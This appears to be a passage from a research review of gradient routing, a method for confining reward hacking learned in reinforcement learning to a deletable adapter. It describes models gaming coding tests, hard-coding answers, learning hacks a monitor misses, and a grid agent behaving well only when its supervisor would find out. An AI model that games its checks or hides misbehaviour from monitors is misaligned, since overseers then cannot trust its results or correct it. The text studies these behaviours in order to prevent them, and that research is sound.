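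Deletion also seems to remove the knowledge rather than just hide it. After Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, relearning it took 350 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 50 after a standard unlearning method and 325 to 350 for models that had never seen the biology articles. The routed model had the same general knowledge as an ordinary model trained with about 5 per cent less computation.

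The evidence about the mechanism is less clear. With all masks off, Spanish text changed the deletable weights much more than English text did, as expected if absorption occurs. But it changed the kept weights almost as much as English did. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of these changes matters as well as their size. That would reconcile the result with the low leakage, but they did not test it.

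The unlabelled Spanish stories were also a random sample of all the Spanish stories, so the deletable part had learned from labelled stories like them. A monitor in reinforcement learning is more likely to miss one kind of hack consistently than to miss hacks at random, so absorption has to carry over from the kinds it catches to the kind it misses.

### Routing hacks during reinforcement learning

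Cloud and colleagues tried a small version of this problem. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid towards diamonds or ghosts, and could see whether its supervisor would find out which one it reached. Penalising it for reaching ghosts taught it to avoid them only when the supervisor would find out. With routing, supervising 5 per cent of squares worked about as well as supervising 30 per cent did with the other methods.

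Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They freeze the original model and add two small adapters beside the feed-forward block in every layer, which then computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) + g_K(x) + g_D(x).$$

The model writes its attempts with both adapters on. Each attempt updates both adapters unless the monitor flags it. Flagged attempts update only the deletable adapter $g_D$, with their gradient doubled. Without the doubling, a flag would weaken the pressure to learn the attempt, so the monitor would act as a mild penalty. The researchers compute Adam's scaling from the unmasked gradients, because Adam would otherwise cancel the doubling when it rescales the gradients.

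The method also changes how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose that two flagged hacks and an honest solution each earn 1 and a failure earns 0. With the usual average of 0.75, the honest solution gets an advantage of 0.25 and the failure gets −0.75, so the kept adapter would learn mainly from the failure. Leaving the flagged attempts out of the average changes these advantages to 0.5 and −0.5. A small share of training also happens with the deletable adapter off, in a separate "anchor" environment that doesn't reward the hack.

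The main test used Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model returns a solution and the test that checks it, and earns full reward if the solution passes the test. It can cheat by writing a test that always passes, by deleting the rule that each number may be used once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor catches every test that always passes but none of the other hacks. Initial fine-tuning gave the model a hack rate of 4.7 per cent so that it would reliably discover the hacks.

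Without a defence, the model hacked in most of its answers. A reward penalty eliminated the hack that the monitor could see, but the model deleted the rule in about 26 per cent of answers instead. A developer relying on that monitor would have thought the model was clean. With routing, the model used the visible hack in up to 38 per cent of answers during training. After deletion, it hacked in 1.6 per cent of answers of any kind and solved 79.2 per cent of problems in a version without loopholes, compared with 60.2 per cent before reinforcement learning. (Elsewhere the paper puts this gain at about 16 points, not 19.)

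A control without routing, which updated both adapters on everything and then deleted one, solved as many problems but hacked in about 22 per cent of answers. This is good evidence that the masks matter. Inoculation prompting left more hacking and solved fewer problems, but this comparison is weaker because inoculation ran at three times the learning rate, which the researchers had not tuned for it. When they changed the task so that only half the prompts allowed hacks, inoculation did as well as routing.

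The Countdown result also provides little evidence about absorption, because the model never started using the hacks that the monitor misses. Ward and colleagues explain that once a model earns full reward with the visible hack, it gains nothing by finding another. A penalty removes that reward, which makes the hidden hacks worth finding. Routing may therefore have worked here because it left the easiest hack in place until the end of training.

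### When the monitor's blind spot matters

Six smaller environments come closer to testing absorption, because in some of them the model kept producing hidden hacks throughout training. In one, SmolLM2-135M answers questions such as what colour a banana is, and gets a small extra reward for using the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor misses "indeed", and under a penalty the model learned to say it every time. Across the six environments, routing left less hacking than any other method and raised task scores above the original model's, although penalties often raised them further.

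The monitor still affected some of the reward in these runs. Ward and colleagues had trouble designing suitable anchor environments for such a weak model, so they used the same tasks as anchors and penalised attempts that the monitor flagged. These anchor tasks made up a fifth of each batch. Without any anchor training, task scores fell to nearly zero in two environments and below the original model's in a third.

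Routing often reduced hacking substantially even when the monitor flagged only a random tenth of the hacks it could recognise. The kind of hack it recognised could matter much more. When the researchers swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks in an arithmetic environment, the routed model hacked about 60 per cent of the time. The same swap did little harm in two other environments, where a substantial share of the hacks remained detectable. The researchers had set up all six environments so that an undefended model would often learn the detectable hacks, which favours routing, though they did not adjust the split between detectable and undetectable hacks to suit their method.

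Ward and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-32B on records of agents doing programming tasks. Half of the records contained hacks, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When a prompt told the finished model to look for hacks, it hacked on none of 99 new tasks. The untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data both hacked on about 30 per cent, and a model trained with both adapters but no routing hacked on about 80 per cent. Without the prompt, models trained with most of the methods hacked on fewer than 5 per cent of tasks, and the results showed no clear difference between those methods. Each method had only one training run, and the hacks left unlabelled were again chosen at random.

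Surprisingly, routing did better than perfect filtering, which removes every bad example. This may be because the adapter that the developer later deletes acts like the vector in preventative steering. While it pushes the model towards hacking, honest examples would teach the kept adapter to push back, and that push would remain after the deletion. Ward and colleagues place their method in the same family as preventative steering and inoculation, but they didn't test this explanation. They also note that a model that won't hack when told to is failing to follow an instruction.

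They call their evidence for absorption itself weak. In their small environments, gradient sizes did not differ between adapters as clearly as Shilov and colleagues had found. A deletable adapter could also help simply by making hidden hacks more predictable, so that both adapters learn less from them, without the deletable adapter absorbing a larger share of that learning.

The deletable adapter also picks up some useful learning. Deleting it lowered performance by 3 to 7 points on four variants of other coding tasks. On a fifth variant, the adapter had learned a hack that Countdown-Code doesn't allow. With the adapter on, the model hard-coded the expected answers to LeetCode problems about 41 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for the original model. So the hacking learned by one part can be broader than the hacking in its training examples, which is desirable if the aim is to delete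 it.

### Replacing the labels with a vector

All of these experiments need someone or something to label hacks. A small experiment from July 2026, which Ward and colleagues cite as concurrent work, tried to use a steering vector instead. The experimenter computed a hacking vector by difference of means from about 20 programming problems, each with a cheating and an honest solution. An attempt that scored high along this vector would update only the deletable adapter.

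The experiment trained Qwen3-4B on a reduced version of the overwrite-tests environment, with about 32 attempts per step, and tested it on 32 held-out problems. To save time, the experimenter added four ready-made hacks to every batch for the first 30 steps. The hack rate was 0.323 with ordinary training and 0 with routing by the hacking vector.

As a placebo, the experimenter built a second vector in the same way from a contrast between vampires and werewolves. It also reduced hacking to 0, because the added hacks came from another source while the model had written everything else. A vector could therefore separate hacks from honest attempts by picking up the difference in style, even if it was built from a contrast unrelated to hacking.

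With a random direction, the model still hacked on three of 32 problems (0.094). The difference between three hacks and none could easily be chance, though the experimenter took it as a sign that meaningful directions work better. The random direction was also not a matched control because, unlike the other two, it lay outside the space that the adapter uses.

The experimenter then removed the added hacks and tested whether vectors could sort the model's own attempts. The score was

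$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R},$$

where $P$ is precision, the share of flagged attempts that are hacks, and $R$ is recall, the share of hacks that are flagged. This version gives more weight to precision. The columns show which examples supplied the vector, and the rows where in the model the experimenter measured it.

| Place in the model | True labels | Pairs written by the model | Hand-written pairs | Vampires and werewolves |
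|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Weight gradients | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Adapter's inner space | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Adapter output | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

No vector made without labels from the run scored above 0.45. If precision and recall are equal at that score, more than half of the flagged attempts are not hacks. In the weight gradients, the placebo scored higher than the hand-written hacking pairs. At the adapter's output, the model's own pairs scored higher than a vector fitted to the true labels, so the scores are probably also quite noisy.

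The experimenter favoured precision because a wrong flag sends an honest solution to the adapter that will be deleted. Shilov and colleagues varied such errors in their Spanish experiment, although the experimenter believed that nobody had tested their effect. Routing usually removed more Spanish than filtering with the same labels, even with many false flags, unless the labels caught all the Spanish. This suggests that wrong flags are a greater risk to useful skills than to the removal. But the comparison is with filtering, which also loses the wrongly flagged data, and a tenth of the English text always had correct labels.

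### Starting one adapter from the hacking direction

If absorption depends on which part already has the relevant features, a developer might not need to sort attempts. The experimenter therefore built the hacking direction into the deletable adapter's starting weights, built the same direction with the opposite sign into the kept adapter's, and updated both adapters on every attempt. After 30 steps, the model hacked at a rate of 0.529 with both adapters on and 0.195 with the deletable one removed, a reduction of 63 per cent. It solved 17.2 per cent of problems honestly.

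A control reversed the signs, so that the kept adapter started with the hacking direction. If the direction determines which adapter learns to hack, most of the hacking should have stayed in the deployed model. The deployed model's hack rate was 0.22, and it solved 15 per cent of problems. On 32 problems, the difference between 0.195 and 0.22 is less than one hack. The experimenter thinks the control shows that the sign had some effect, but these figures give little support for that.

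Deleting half of what the model had learned may explain most of the reduction. Only the runs with the hacking direction or its reverse included deleting an adapter, so the experiment did not test deletion by itself. In Ward and colleagues' control without routing, the hacking rate after deletion was about 22 per cent, whereas most of the undefended model's answers were hacks. Anchor training and a lower learning rate may also have contributed to the difference.

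The type of adapter may have been another obstacle. The experiment used two LoRA adapters on the same weights, and Ward and colleagues found that LoRA localises behaviour less well than their feed-forward adapters. They consider the extreme case where each adapter is a full matrix and the layer computes with $W + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$. The loss then has the same gradient with respect to $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, whatever either has learned, so every unmasked example updates both in the same way. Low-rank adapters don't behave exactly like this, but they may show the same tendency. Feed-forward adapters have separate inner units, so what one has already learned can affect how much more it learns, as in the toy example above.

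### What a placebo has to match

The vampire vector exposes a weakness in controls that use only random directions. Such controls are common, including in the tests of preventative steering, but they can't show that a direction's effect comes from the meaning the researchers intended. A direction computed from two sets of real text may capture style, length, source or whatever the model learned most recently, and a random direction will mostly miss these.

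Fel and colleagues used only a random direction as a control. A direction built the same way, but from the contrast between two kinds of ordinary software answer, would have tested whether the penalty worked because their direction represented hacking. Grant and colleagues used a more closely matched control, replacing the "evil" vector with a sycophancy vector.

Conversely, a vector from an apparently neutral contrast can affect behaviour that nobody associated with it. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* contrasts prompts containing a promise of automated grading with prompts containing a promise of human grading. Steering Qwen3.6-27B with the resulting vector changed how often it took violent actions, stated falsehoods and hacked rewards. A single placebo could therefore overlap with the target by chance, so using several unrelated contrasts would be safer.

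Both the examples and the directions need matching. In the first routing set-up, hacks and honest attempts came from different writers, and no choice of control vector would have fixed that. Wong, Engels and Nanda also took hacks for their probe from other models, but the probe then had to work on attempts that all came from the model in training. The July experimenter could have kept the shortcut by adding honest solutions from the same source as the hacks.
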